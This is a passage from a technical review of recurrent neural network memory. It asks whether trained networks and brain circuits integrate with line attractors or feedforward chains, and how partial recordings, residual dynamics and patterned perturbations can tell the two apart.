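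Later stages are weaker, so the readout has to amplify them. To match the target e^(−c*t), it must amplify the stage n links down by ((1 − c*)/σ)ⁿ. The total amplification over infinitely many stages is finite only if 1 − c* is less than σ, the condition that Bordelon and colleagues derive for lazy learning of slow targets. A perfect integrator has c* = 0, so it would need σ to be greater than 1, which would make the initial network unstable. A stable random network therefore cannot become a perfect integrator through lazy learning.

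A short trial needs only a few stages. Fifteen keep 99.98% of a pulse for 5τ. With σ = 0.9, the readout must amplify the last of them by a factor of 4.4, which is easy. With σ = 0.5, the factor is about 16,000. On short trials, a network with large random weights could therefore integrate well by using its hidden chain, while one with small weights would almost have to develop a new mechanism. This calculation shows only that the chain is available, and how often training uses it is an empirical question.

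### Surveys of trained integrators

Qian and Pehlevan (2025) offer the most direct evidence in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their nonlinear networks received two noisy streams of numbers and a cue that selected one, and had to output the running total of the selected stream at every step. The researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points at each of four sizes of initial weights, from 0.01 to 1.5 on a scale comparable to σ.

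All 40 networks developed a line of approximate fixed points for each cue, as in several earlier studies of the same task. The search for these points included places where activity drifts slowly, so a slightly leaky line would also count. Even the largest initial weights did not produce a chain. The hidden chain in the lazy-learning theory arises in very large linear networks whose weights barely change, and these smaller nonlinear networks evidently trained differently.

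Qian and Pehlevan then looked for other solutions by training a new network on the same task with a penalty for resembling a trained reference network. The penalty grew the more accurately linear regression could predict the reference network's activity from the new network's. A penalty on prediction in the opposite direction would have been easy to evade, because the new network could have contained a copy of the reference solution along with a large amount of unrelated activity. The penalty also ignored activity that affects the output, since two networks that give the right answer must resemble each other there.

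The new networks integrated using oscillations. Their fixed points were unstable, and activity spiralled away from them. The networks had no marginally stable patterns, which neither grow nor decay and which a line attractor uses to hold its total. In the reference network, the cue determined which region of state space the activity occupied, whereas in the new network it determined the shape of the activity's path.

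Qian and Pehlevan tested whether such a solution still works on trials longer and noisier than those used in training. A network trained to differ from both the reference and the first oscillating network remained accurate on longer trials, and it did somewhat better than the standard networks when inputs were very noisy. The standard networks were usually more accurate under the training conditions.

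These oscillating networks show that gradient descent can find a good integrator without a line attractor when the training objective is changed, but ordinary training produced a line attractor in all 40 attempts. Because a network can also integrate by oscillating, ruling out a chain does not establish that it uses an attractor.

Other tasks give more varied results under ordinary training. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several tasks on which networks with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of types. Activity recorded on the trained stimuli partly predicted the type. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for the same task and error measure, and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across many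 independent runs. These results don't contradict the survey of integrators, but they show that uniform solutions on one task are no reason to expect them on another.

### Tasks with a fixed delay

Many memory tasks require a response at a set time after a cue. A network trained on these tasks can learn the timing of the trial as well as the item, so it has less need for a memory that could last indefinitely.

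*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (February 2025 version) tested this in more than 35,000 networks. Each network received one of two cues and, after a delay, had to respond on the matching output. Some networks stored the cue on a slow-point manifold (a slow manifold of the kind described earlier), and others used a limit cycle. In smaller demonstration networks, the two mechanisms gave equivalent results within the trial and differed only afterwards, when the slow-point networks settled and the limit-cycle networks repeated their sequence.

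The mechanism that appeared depended on details an experimenter might consider minor. Longer delays, higher learning rates and a rule that the network must return to silence after responding all favoured limit cycles. In the demonstration networks, requiring 30 milliseconds of silence was enough to make limit cycles predominate, and in the large survey the same rule eliminated slow-point solutions. One demonstration network formed a slow-point manifold early in training and later replaced it with a limit cycle, so the result also depends on when training stops.

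The learning rate affects which mechanism training produces because slow points are harder to learn. In simplified models of each mechanism, training fails above a maximum learning rate. This maximum scales with the inverse fourth or fifth power of the delay for slow points, and the inverse second or third power for limit cycles. Doubling the delay cuts it by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points, but only 4 to 8 for limit cycles. At rates between the two limits, every network that learns the task will have a limit cycle. A survey that keeps only the successful networks would then find only limit cycles, because the learning rate had excluded slow points.

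Slow points can also store something for a limited time without any fixed point. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, describe this with one equation for a state κ that starts at zero:

dκ/dt = r + κ²

If r is slightly above zero, κ moves slowly through the region near zero and then rises rapidly, at a time of about π/(2√r). A delay of 100 time units needs an r of about 0.00025. If r is slightly below zero, two fixed points appear, and κ settles at one of them and stays there. Whether the memory is permanent thus depends on the sign of r, which is hard to determine from trials much shorter than the delay. Dinc and colleagues call the slow region a ghost, because it remains after the fixed points have vanished. A ghost, like a chain, holds information for a limited time, but the information stays in one place instead of moving from stage to stage.

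Unlike integration, these tasks require the output to change after a period without any input, and a state that stays exactly where it is cannot produce that change. The results show that requiring a response at a set time can push training away from permanent memories, but they provide little evidence about how often integrators become chains.

A network trained with one fixed delay may fail at any other. In *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, networks trained to reproduce a remembered angle after a fixed delay had an average error of 16 degrees at that delay, but 87 and 81 degrees on two sets of new delays. Random guessing gives an average error of 90 degrees, so the networks did little better than chance at the new delays. According to the paper, unpredictable delays typically lead to more stable activity, such as attractor states, in both trained networks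 and mice.

Qian and Pehlevan's results on a similar task partly support this. When delays varied randomly, all their standard networks stored the angle on a ring of fixed points, but a network trained with the similarity penalty under the same random delays kept it in a rotating pattern of activity. Varying the delay therefore encourages attractors but does not require them. It also does not extend the horizon, because a feedforward chain as long as the longest delay would still pass every trial.

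Regularization, an extra term in the training objective that favours some kinds of solution, could also affect which mechanism a network learns. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) describes a term that encourages some units' activity to stay consistent over time. On a delayed addition task with 40-step trials, applying it to 20 of a network's 40 units made learning faster. Activity in a chain keeps moving from unit to unit, so a term like this ought to favour persistent activity over chains. However, the evidence on this task covers the speed and success of learning, not which mechanism the networks used.

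### From a tendency to a single network

When trials are too short to distinguish a line attractor from a feedforward chain, observing perfect integration doesn't change the odds between them. If other networks trained the same way almost always have line attractors, we can start with odds that favor a line attractor.

Qian and Pehlevan's 40 independent training runs produced no exceptions, which gives 95% confidence that exceptions occur in less than about 7% of runs. For a single size of initial weights, with ten runs, the limit is 26%. Researchers can usually lower the limit for an artificial network by repeating the training with new random initial weights. About 300 runs without an exception would bring it down to 1%, but researchers would still have to examine the internal activity or weights of the network from each run.

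These percentages apply only to networks trained in the same way. Changing the learning rate, the length of the delay or what the network must do after responding can change which mechanism training usually produces, as the fixed-delay tasks show.

The theorems don't depend on counting runs. If a linear network is symmetric and balanced and fits three steps exactly, it is an integrator. But checking these conditions requires the weights, and a network that meets them only approximately may still make errors on long trials.

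For a brain, the argument is weaker still, because nobody knows its learning rule or initial connections well enough to say which artificial networks are comparable. Qian and Pehlevan doubt that the bias of gradient descent always matches that of biological circuits. They point to recordings in which activity keeps changing while an animal remembers something. They also cite work by Pagan and colleagues on context-dependent decisions, in which a large population of trained networks covered only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with the neural data. If many trained models of a brain area all contain line attractors, the agreement may therefore come from how researchers trained them.

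## Can recordings of a network's activity identify the mechanism?

Recordings of every unit can usually distinguish a memory that stays in a single pattern of activity from one that moves between patterns, even on trials too short for the outputs to differ. Recordings of a small fraction of the units are much less reliable. Models fitted to these partial recordings tend to contain a line attractor whether or not the network has one, partly because researchers prefer models with few state variables.

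### What a complete recording adds

After a pulse, the activity of the three-stage chain goes through (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while the two-unit line attractor stays at (0.5, 0.5). The cosine of the angle between the patterns at two times is 1 if they differ only in size and 0 if they are at right angles. It is always 1 for the line attractor, and 0 for both the plain chain and its rewired twin. Leaky units blur the patterns only a little. In the hundred-stage leaky chain, the cosine between the patterns two and four seconds after a pulse is about 0.03.

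A noise-free recording of a linear network also contains information about the connections. Each pair of successive states shows what the matrix A does to one pattern of activity, so N independent patterns determine all of A. Short trials may not produce that many. For example, if the input were spread equally over both units, complete recordings of the four two-unit networks described earlier would be identical, although only one of them is a line attractor.

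The closing weight e in the five-unit chain is hidden for a similar reason. On trials that start from zero, e has no effect until step 6, so a complete recording of a five-step trial shows that the memory moves along the chain, but not whether it will return to the start.

Noise inside the network can fill both gaps. A random disturbance in unit 5 at step 1 reappears in unit 1 at step 2, multiplied by e. In the line attractor, a random difference between the units halves at each step. The fluctuations that experimenters usually average away can therefore contain information missing from the average response.

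### When a moving memory looks still

A chain can produce almost constant activity if its last stage is much more active than the others. Suppose each of the first four units in the five-unit chain has an extra link of weight 10 to unit 5. After a pulse, unit 5's activity is 10, 10, 10 and 11 at steps 2 to 5, and then 0. The cosine between the network's activity patterns at steps 2 and 3 is 0.99. The memory is still a small pulse moving through the other units, and all the eigenvalues remain zero.

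The activity of an attractor can also change during a delay. If a pulse enters only one unit of the two-unit line attractor, the activity starts at (1, 0) and approaches (0.5, 0.5), and the cosine between the two patterns is 0.71. Brain recordings also contain activity unrelated to the stored total. *Delay activity dynamics* (2018) reports that elapsed time can be read from neural activity during delays, and more precisely in tasks where timing matters. Much of this information comes from neurons whose firing ramps steadily up or down. The paper concludes that the data rule out simple attractor models, but a network could hold a total on a line attractor while other activity ramps.

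Comparing trials with different inputs helps separate the stored total from other activity. At each delay, the experimenter can regress every unit's activity on pulse size. The coefficients form the pattern that represents the pulse, without any activity that is the same on all trials. In an attractor with added ramps, this pattern soon stops changing, whereas in an ordinary chain it keeps changing. The method does not work for a chain with a dominant last stage, because that stage's activity also depends on the pulse.

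### Two integrators, one diagnosis

Qian and colleagues tested whether a model fitted to a partial recording can distinguish the two mechanisms. They built two 500-unit linear networks that solved the same integration task. One was an approximate line attractor, with one eigenvalue at 0.999 and the rest at 0.2. The other was a functionally feedforward chain of 500 patterns. Each pattern drove the next, and all of them drove the last through extra links of strength 0.5.

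The researchers recorded 25 units, or 5% of each network, on a trial lasting 50τ, where τ is the time constant of a single unit. They then fitted a latent linear dynamical system, a model in which hidden variables, here five, evolve linearly and each unit's activity is a weighted sum of them. They gave the fitting procedure the true input.

Both fits matched the recorded activity very well. To identify the mechanism, the researchers calculated a time constant for each eigenvalue λ of the fitted model, τ/|1 − Re λ|, where Re λ is its real part. They then compared the two longest time constants, τ1 and τ2, using the line-attractor score:

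log2(τ1/τ2)

Nair and colleagues had introduced this score in a study of aggression and the mouse hypothalamus, and treated values above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. A score of 1 means that the slowest pattern lasts twice as long as the next slowest. Both fitted models scored above 6, which means that the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long. Classifying the model as a line attractor was correct for the actual line attractor, although the fit underestimated its longest time constant. It was incorrect for the chain, whose true score is 0 because all its true eigenvalues are zero.

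The score also doesn't measure how long the memory lasts in absolute terms. A network with eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0 scores 1.3, which is above the threshold, but its slowest pattern has a time constant of only 2.5τ.

The task made the chain especially hard to recognise. The trial lasted only a tenth as long as the chain's memory, and the input entered all 500 patterns equally, so most of each pulse started far from the end of the chain. In the response to a brief pulse, calculated from the published weights, the output rises to 1.04 within about 5τ and is still 0.95 at the end of the trial. After the initial rise, about 99% of the squared activity is in the last pattern, and the cosine between the activity patterns at 5τ and 50τ is above 0.999, so even a complete recording of the response would show an almost constant pattern.

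A leaky attractor with a time constant of about 480τ would produce the same slow decline. At 600τ, the attractor would still hold about 29% of the pulse, while the chain would have lost all of it. The fitted model can therefore describe the recorded trial accurately but predict longer ones incorrectly.

### Why missing units look like self-excitation

To explain the error, Qian and colleagues analysed a simpler case in which independent noise drives every unit and the recording lasts forever. The fitted model has one unit for each recorded unit. Fitting it is essentially a regression that predicts each unit's rate of change from the current activity of all the recorded units. If the recording covers the whole network, the regression recovers the true connections. Otherwise, it attributes the influence of unrecorded units to recorded units with similar activity.

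In symmetric networks, this error cannot create a false attractor with a long memory, because when the eigenvalues are ranked from largest to smallest, each fitted one is no larger than the true one of the same rank. A true line attractor also remains recognisable. Suppose the network's largest eigenvalue is 1 − ε, the others are well below 1, and the recording covers d of its D units. If the attractor's pattern is spread randomly over the units, the largest fitted eigenvalue is lower than the true one by at most order εD/d.

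If 5% of the units are recorded in a symmetric network with eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.2, the bound implies that the largest fitted eigenvalue is at least 0.97. The longest fitted time constant could then be as short as 32τ, compared with a true value of 1,000τ, but the line-attractor score would still be at least 4.7. In that case, the fit would identify the attractor but badly underestimate how long its memory lasts.

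In a chain, missing units make the memory of the recorded ones look longer than it is. Suppose an experimenter records only the last unit of a chain of D leaky units. The unit before it provides its input but is missing from the recording. The activity of the two units is very similar, because one is a smoothed copy of the other. The regression therefore uses the last unit's own activity in place of the missing input, and the fitted unit appears to excite itself. The covariances that Qian and colleagues derive give a fitted eigenvalue of about

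1 − ½√(π/D)

For a 500-unit chain this is 0.96, which corresponds to a time constant of 25τ, even though the unit does not excite itself. Making the chain four times as long doubles the fitted time constant.

More generally, Qian and colleagues prove that when only the last d stages are recorded, lengthening the chain brings the fitted network closer to a chain of d stages in which the earliest stage never loses its activity. One eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach 0, as in a line attractor. Recording for longer does not correct this, because the proof already assumes an infinitely long recording.

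Even when every unit is recorded, a chain's eigenvalues are also very sensitive to small changes in its connections. In a 25-unit chain, adding a connection of weight one millionth from the last unit back to the first gives all 25 eigenvalues a magnitude of 0.58 instead of zero. A tiny error in the estimated connections can therefore make a chain look as if its patterns sustain themselves.

### Low-rank and nonlinear networks

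When some units go unrecorded, even a network with a very short memory can look like an attractor. In a low-rank network, the units influence each other through only a few patterns of activity. Qian and colleagues studied networks of rank r in which r input patterns drive r output patterns, which drive nothing further. Such a network is a two-stage chain whose eigenvalues are all zero. With strong connections and a long recording, however, the fitted model has r eigenvalues close to 1. In simulations with finite recordings and little noise, it had r − 1 of them, so a rank-2 network looked like a line attractor and a rank-3 network like a plane of fixed points.

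In the simplest case, one input pattern drives one output pattern with weight g, and both receive independent noise. If the experimenter records only the output pattern, the fitted eigenvalue is, in theory, g²/(g² + 2). With g = 10, the fitted time constant is 51τ. The fitted model then predicts a correlation of 0.91 between the output pattern's activity at two times 5τ apart, but the true correlation is about 0.04. The fit is wrong because the regression compares only neighbouring moments, and smoothed noise changes little from one moment to the next even when nothing sustains it. In this case, comparing the model with the data over longer intervals would show the error.

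Fitted models with nonlinear units can have other errors, because saturation keeps their activity bounded even when an eigenvalue is above 1. In one set of tests, the true connections had eigenvalues of 0.5 ± 0.5i, so small disturbances oscillated and died away. Many fitted models had eigenvalues with real parts above 1 and a limit cycle that the real network lacked. In other tests, fitted models had false stable fixed points or missed real ones.

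Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods on the nonlinear networks:

- maximum a posteriori estimation, the regression described above
- CORNN, which uses convex optimization
- backpropagation through time, which is gradient descent applied to the network's whole sequence of states
- FORCE, which repeatedly corrects the weights by least squares

All four produced the wrong attractor structure when the recording covered 5% or 10% of the units. Adding 200 hidden units to a model trained by backpropagation, to stand in for the unrecorded ones, did not fix this. The extra units allow the model to contain a chain, but training only optimises the match to the recorded activity, so it does not favour the correct mechanism.

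Qian and colleagues also tried delay embeddings, which describe the current state by a list of recent measurements and require no fitted equations. The two integrators looked similar under this method too. But the longest list covered only about 4τ, while the trial lasted 50τ and the chain's memory about 500τ, so the result is limited evidence against delay embeddings in general. They leave a fuller test to future work.

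### The preference for small models

Researchers usually choose the fewest hidden variables that account for a set share of the variance in the recorded activity. Qian and colleagues found that this procedure would select at most two for these integrators. Two variables cannot represent a long chain of fast stages. Even five stages could relay a signal for 50τ only if each held its activity for about 10τ, which requires eigenvalues of 0.9. A small model can therefore fit a long memory only with large eigenvalues, which make it look like an attractor. The theory of minimal realizations favours the one-unit integrator for the same reason.

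In the simulated chain, the first 499 patterns contain the memory but account for only about 1% of the squared activity. A rule that keeps 95% of the variance could discard all of them. Without their input, the last pattern would decay with time constant τ.

One remedy is to let the model's number of state variables grow with the data. Suppose a pulse enters the first stage of a noise-free, discrete-time chain, with each of its 500 stages spread randomly over 500 units. The Hankel-matrix test described earlier shows that a model needs at least 49 state variables to reproduce a recording of 25 units over 50 steps. For a line attractor whose input is aligned with the line, the pulse response requires only one. Longer trials raise the number for the chain until it reaches 500. A recording of 5% of the units can therefore reveal a chain in principle, but noise may hide the extra variables, especially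 when one stage dominates the activity.

Recording more units helps most when the model has enough variables to use them. Richer inputs help by exciting patterns that a single input would not, but they are not enough on their own. The theory above assumes noise in every unit, which excites every pattern, yet a partly recorded chain still looks like an attractor. An unknown slow input from elsewhere can also look like a slow memory within the circuit. A trial that lasts longer than activity takes to pass through the chain gives a more direct answer, because the chain's activity then disappears.

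*Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (2025) compares activity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys with that of trained networks. It finds that the brain activity at the start of each trial behaves like a point attractor, a single state to which nearby states return. The paper acknowledges that this finding is compatible with a line attractor but does not show that the starting states of different trials form one. It suggests fitting a low-dimensional dynamical model to the recorded activity, but Qian and colleagues' results imply that such a model could contain a line attractor even if the brain circuit did not.

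### Small differences between repeated trials

When an experimenter repeats a trial under the same conditions, the activity varies slightly each time. The difference between one trial's activity and the average is called a residual. Galgali, Sahani and Mante, in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (2023), treat residuals as small natural perturbations and estimate what the circuit does to them:

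r(t+1) = A_t r(t) + noise

Here r(t) is the residual at step t, and A_t is a matrix that can change during the trial. The eigenvalues of A_t show whether residuals grow, persist or shrink. Subtracting the average removes any input that is the same on every trial, so the experimenter does not need to know it.

Galgali and colleagues tested the idea on three models of decision-making. In the bistable model, activity starts near a saddle point between two choices, and a small deviation towards one choice grows. In the line-attractor model, a deviation along the line persists. In the point-attractor model, a deviation shrinks, and only continuing input maintains the choice. They compared the models' flow fields, which show how the activity would change from each state, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two fields point in the same direction everywhere.

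| Models compared | Similarity with inputs included | Similarity of residual dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Bistable and line attractor | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Bistable and point attractor | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Line attractor and point attractor | 0.95 | 0.58 |

The inputs made the three models look almost the same, while the residuals separated them.

A feedforward chain should also give a distinctive result, though it was not one of these models. In the three-stage chain, each disturbance moves to the next stage at full strength. The matrix's eigenvalues are all zero, but its singular values, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks activity, are 1, 1 and 0. In the symmetric two-unit line attractor, both the eigenvalues and the singular values are 1 and 0.5. Galgali and colleagues estimate both quantities, so their method could in principle detect a chain if the recording covered enough of it.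 If every unit were recorded, the method could also measure the closing weight e within a five-step trial.

### How to estimate residual dynamics

Galgali and colleagues first combined recording sessions by expressing each session's activity in terms of 20 patterns with similar time courses across sessions. They then subtracted the average for each condition and looked for the part of the residuals that predicts later residuals, which leaves out measurement noise that is independent from one moment to the next. To find this part, they used a Hankel matrix of covariances instead of impulse responses. Eight dimensions worked best for the monkey data.

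The last two steps are a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts each residual from earlier ones, which gives a less noisy estimate of it. The second stage predicts the next residual from this estimate, and its coefficients form the matrix A_t.

The first stage is necessary because noise in a predictor weakens its apparent effect. If half the variance of a measured residual is measurement noise, ordinary regression gives an eigenvalue of 0.5 for a memory that persists perfectly. With a single variable and one earlier measurement, the two-stage estimate is

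Cov(r(t+1), r(t−1)) / Cov(r(t), r(t−1))

where Cov is the covariance across trials. Independent measurement noise affects neither covariance. In simulations, this method recovered the true eigenvalues, while ordinary regression consistently underestimated them.

### What the residuals showed in monkeys

Galgali and colleagues applied the method to prefrontal recordings from two monkeys (164 sessions from one and 80 from the other) that judged the direction of visual motion and reported it with an eye movement. The residuals decayed throughout the task, and they decayed faster around the eye movement. The average activity rotated strongly during eye movements, but the residual dynamics suggested that inputs from other brain areas caused the rotation.

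This consistent decay is evidence against a bistable mechanism in which the recorded area amplifies small deviations. It does not rule out a slightly leaky line attractor. It also does not rule out a chain, because the main comparison did not include one.

Slow inputs can make residuals appear to last longer than the circuit would hold them. Suppose the recorded area keeps a fraction λ2 of its activity at each step, and the fluctuations in its input come from another area that keeps a fraction λ1. Without measurement noise, regressing each residual on the previous one gives

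(λ1 + λ2) / (1 + λ1λ2)

With λ1 = 0.9 and λ2 = 0.5, the result is 0.97, higher than either true value. If the recorded area has no memory, the result is λ1. The formula is unchanged if the two areas swap values, so we cannot tell from the residuals which area holds the memory. Because this error usually makes decay look slower, it does not undermine the finding that the monkeys' residuals decayed, but it would be a serious problem for a claim that residuals persist in a line attractor.

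In the extreme case, each trial has its own constant input. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* models variability between trials with such an input, a small bias. The stimulus in the paper's task was identical across trials of the same condition, so the differences more likely came from internal states such as engagement or satiety. A constant bias corresponds to λ1 = 1, and the formula then gives 1 for any λ2 between −1 and 1, so even a circuit that forgets quickly would look like a perfect line attractor.

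Partial recording is also a problem. The eight dimensions used for the monkey data accounted for 68% of the variance in one monkey's average activity, and unrecorded neurons could have affected the rest of the circuit. If the recording misses the earlier stages of a long chain, the recorded stages can again appear to sustain themselves. Subtracting the average also removes any drift that is the same on every trial, and an experimenter who doesn't know the inputs cannot tell where the fixed points are. An eigenvalue of 1 would therefore show that small deviations persist near the average path, but not that there is a line of fixed points. Perturbing the activity avoids the uncertainty about slow natural fluctuations, because the experimenter knows when the perturbation ended.

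## Which perturbations of the internal state separate the two mechanisms?

The most useful perturbation takes the pattern of activity that carries the memory late in one trial and imposes it at the start of another. On a line attractor the pattern lasts, but in a feedforward chain the activity soon passes through the remaining stages and dies out. Perturbations in arbitrary directions are harder to interpret because most of their effect fades in both mechanisms. But they can reveal parts of a network that activity never reaches during the task, however long the trial.

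A kick is a sudden change in the activity of some units, after which the network runs without further perturbation. If a kick adds the pattern d to the state of a linear network, it changes the output k steps later by C A^k d. This change does not depend on the inputs, so an experimenter can deliver the kick during an ordinary trial and compare the output with that of an unkicked trial.

### Kicks within a short trial

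In the five-unit chain, a perturbation of unit k shifts the output for 6 − k steps, including the step when it occurs, and then stops affecting it. The table shows a five-step trial with inputs 2, −1 and 3, followed by two steps with no input. At step 2, the experimenter adds 1 either to a single unit of the chain or to the total stored on the line attractor.

| Kick at step 2 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
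|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (either network) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Line attractor | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chain, unit 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chain, unit 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Chain, unit 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Chain, unit 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The kick to unit 2 would leave the chain only at step 6, so on this trial it looks the same as a kick to the attractor. Kicks further down the chain separate the two networks within five steps. If the kick is as large as the noise in each reading, and the noise is independent between readings, kicking unit 5 gives 1.5 nats of evidence per trial. Two trials then give expected odds of 20 to 1. Unkicked trials of this length give no evidence.

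Kicks, like random disturbances, can reveal the closing weight e within five steps. A kick of size 1 to unit 5 at step 1 shifts the output by e from step 2 onwards.

In the two-unit line attractor, adding 1 to the first unit is a perturbation of (1, 0), the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which lies along the line, and (0.5, −0.5), which lies across it. The part along the line persists, while the part across it halves at every step, and the total remains 1 higher.

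Khona and Fiete list three signatures of an attractor in a real system: its states stay within a small subset of the possible states, they return to that subset after a perturbation, and they are stable there for a long time without external input. The return is weak evidence against a feedforward chain, because a chain also resumes its normal course once the perturbation has passed through its last stage. Stronger evidence for an attractor is that a perturbation along the line of stable states persists.

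### Why a brief effect does not refute an attractor

Most directions in a large attractor network lie off the line, so a perturbation can fade quickly even when the network has a perfect memory. Even a perturbation that points nearly along the line may not last. An example is the partly feedforward attractor from the discussion of longer delays, with A = [1 1; 0 0.5] and readout weights (1, 1). Along its line of fixed points, only unit 1 is active.

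The kick (2, −1) has 80% of its squared size in unit 1, but it halves at each step, to (1, −0.5) and then (0.5, −0.25), and decays toward zero. A kick to unit 2 alone is at right angles to the line, but it changes the output by 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching a permanent change of 2.

The lasting effect of a kick depends on the left eigenvector w, which satisfies wᵀA = wᵀ. If v is the pattern along the line, scaled so that wᵀv = 1, then a kick d eventually leaves a displacement of (wᵀd)v. In a symmetric network w and v point in the same direction. In this network v is (1, 0) and w is (1, 2), so the lasting part is the kick to unit 1 plus twice the kick to unit 2, which is zero for the kick (2, −1).

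An experimenter who doesn't know w can kick the network with the activity pattern that still carries the pulse late in a trial. In an attractor, everything off the line has decayed by then, so the attractor must be able to hold this pattern. If the experimenter imposes the pattern at the start of a new trial and it fades well before the end, the network does not store its memory in that pattern alone.

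This test also works on chains whose activity looks constant. In the earlier five-unit chain, where units 1 to 4 each have an extra link of weight 10 to unit 5, unit 5 stays at 10 for three steps after a pulse. But if unit 5 is set to 10 in a silent network, its activity is gone at the next step, because it only relays input from the other units. Similarly, the last pattern in Qian and colleagues' 500-stage chain holds about 99% of the squared activity. If that pattern were imposed by itself, it would fall below 1% of its initial size within 5τ, where τ is the time constant of a single unit.

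### Copying a whole state

Imposing only the dominant pattern differs from copying the entire state, which includes the small activity in all the other patterns. Suppose a network runs for T steps and ends in state s(T), and the experimenter then starts a new trial from s(T). If the network updates by the same rule at every step, it goes through s(T+1), s(T+2) and so on, as it would have if the first trial had continued. A T-step trial from a copied state is therefore the second half of a 2T-step trial. This also holds for nonlinear networks, as long as the copy includes every variable that affects the network's future.

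In Qian and colleagues' chain, a full copy of the activity would keep the memory going, but a copy of only the dominant pattern would not. Comparing the two shows that the 1% of the activity outside that pattern sustains the rest.

In an artificial network, copying the state at the end of one trial to the start of the next is an easy way to extend the horizon. Without copying, distinguishing the hundred-stage leaky chain from a perfect integrator on five-second trials would take about 10^17 trials. With one copy, the pulse is ten seconds old at the end of the second trial, when the chain's output is 0.487 and the integrator's is 1. With the same noise as before, a single reading at that point provides about 53 nats of evidence. Longer chains need more copies. If trials last 50 steps and a pulse enters the first stage of a discrete 500-stage chain, the loss of the pulse shows only after the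 tenth copy.

Copying the total into a new trial is not equivalent to running a longer trial if the network receives a clock signal, an input that varies with the time elapsed in the trial. If this signal erases the memory at the usual end time, a trial extended past that time loses the total, but a total copied into a new trial lasts until that trial ends. A difference between the two results is therefore evidence of a clock signal.

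The equivalence remains even with an internal timer, because the copy includes the timer. In the two-unit nonlinear network described earlier, one unit counts to T and the other holds the total until the count is complete. Copying both units reproduces the loss of the total at the next step. Copying only the total, with the timer reset to zero, preserves the total for another T steps and shows that its unit can hold a value by itself.

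Setting the network to a state copied from a trial shows only what a longer trial would show. Perturbing it in a direction that the task never visits can show more. Suppose unit 1 is a perfect integrator that receives all the input, unit 2 receives no input and multiplies its activity by μ at each step, and the output is the sum of both. If unit 2 starts at zero, it stays at zero however long the trial is, so the output doesn't depend on μ. Adding 1 to unit 2's activity changes the output by 1, then μ, then μ² and so on. With μ = 0.5 the network has a line of states that attracts nearby states, with μ = 1 a disturbance to unit 2 persists, and with μ = 1.2 it grows.

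If the readout also ignores the kicked direction, the experimenter has to record the units. In the two-unit networks that differ only in the exchange weight a, a kick of (1, −1) never affects the output, but the recorded difference between the units is multiplied by 1 − 2a at each step.

### Why a hidden chain needs patterned kicks

In a functionally feedforward network, each unit takes part in many stages, so perturbing one unit disturbs many stages at once. The table shows the change in output of the rewired three-unit chain from the first section.

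| Kick | At the kick | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 alone | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Unit 2 alone | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Unit 3 alone | 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| (−1, 2, 2)/3, first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, −1, 2)/3, second stage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2, −1)/3, third stage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The responses to single-unit kicks rise, fall and change sign, and do not suggest a relay. Patterned kicks, which push some units up and others down at once, reveal the relay's three stages.

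In a noiseless linear network, the experimenter could kick the units one at a time and add up the responses in the right proportions. With noise, this takes far more trials than kicking them together in the pattern. Suppose the stage involves 100 units equally and no unit can take a kick larger than some fixed size. One trial with the patterned kick is then as informative about that stage as 10,000 single-unit trials, because the patterned kick is ten times as large in Euclidean norm and its effect doesn't have to be summed from 100 separate measurements. In a nonlinear network, adding up single-unit responses may give the wrong answer even without noise.

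Random patterns are easier to produce, but their effects can mislead because a feedforward chain can respond more persistently than an attractor. In a discrete chain of 500 stages, a random kick spreads over all the stages, and 90% of its squared size remains 50 steps later. In a symmetric line attractor with 500 units, on average only 1/500 of the squared size lies along the line and remains. If the chain's stages are leaky, they blur the kick and its ups and downs partly cancel, but about a fifth of its size would remain after 50τ, compared with about 4% in the attractor. To interpret a long-lasting response, the experimenter therefore has to check whether the activity stays in one pattern.

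Brain tissue limits which patterns are possible. *A Framework for Closed-Loop All-Optical Control of Cortex-Wide Neural Dynamics* uses control theory to compute stimulation patterns that steer activity along a desired path, but only if its model predicts that the path is controllable. The experimental results so far are preliminary and cover single brain areas.

### How many kicks are enough

If the experimenter can record all N units of a linear network without noise, N linearly independent perturbations are enough to determine the matrix A that maps the network's state from one step to the next. Each perturbation requires one reading when it is applied and another a step later. If the columns of D are the perturbations and the columns of D′ are the resulting changes one step later, then D′ = A D, so A = D′D⁻¹.

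Fewer kicks can be enough if the recording lasts longer, because each later state acts as a new kick. The minimum is the largest number of independent eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. One kick to the first stage of a chain is enough to determine the whole matrix, because it passes through every stage. Qian and colleagues' 500-unit attractor would need 499 kicks, because 499 of its patterns have eigenvalue 0.2.

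If only the output can be measured, N independent kicks with N + 1 readings after each give C, CA, CA² and so on up to CA^N. These determine A if the first N are independent. For the five-unit chain, this takes 30 readings, which fit into five-step trials if the kick comes before the first update. The method fails for the two-unit attractor, where C and CA are both (1, 1), and may also fail for a network with more units than the trial has steps.

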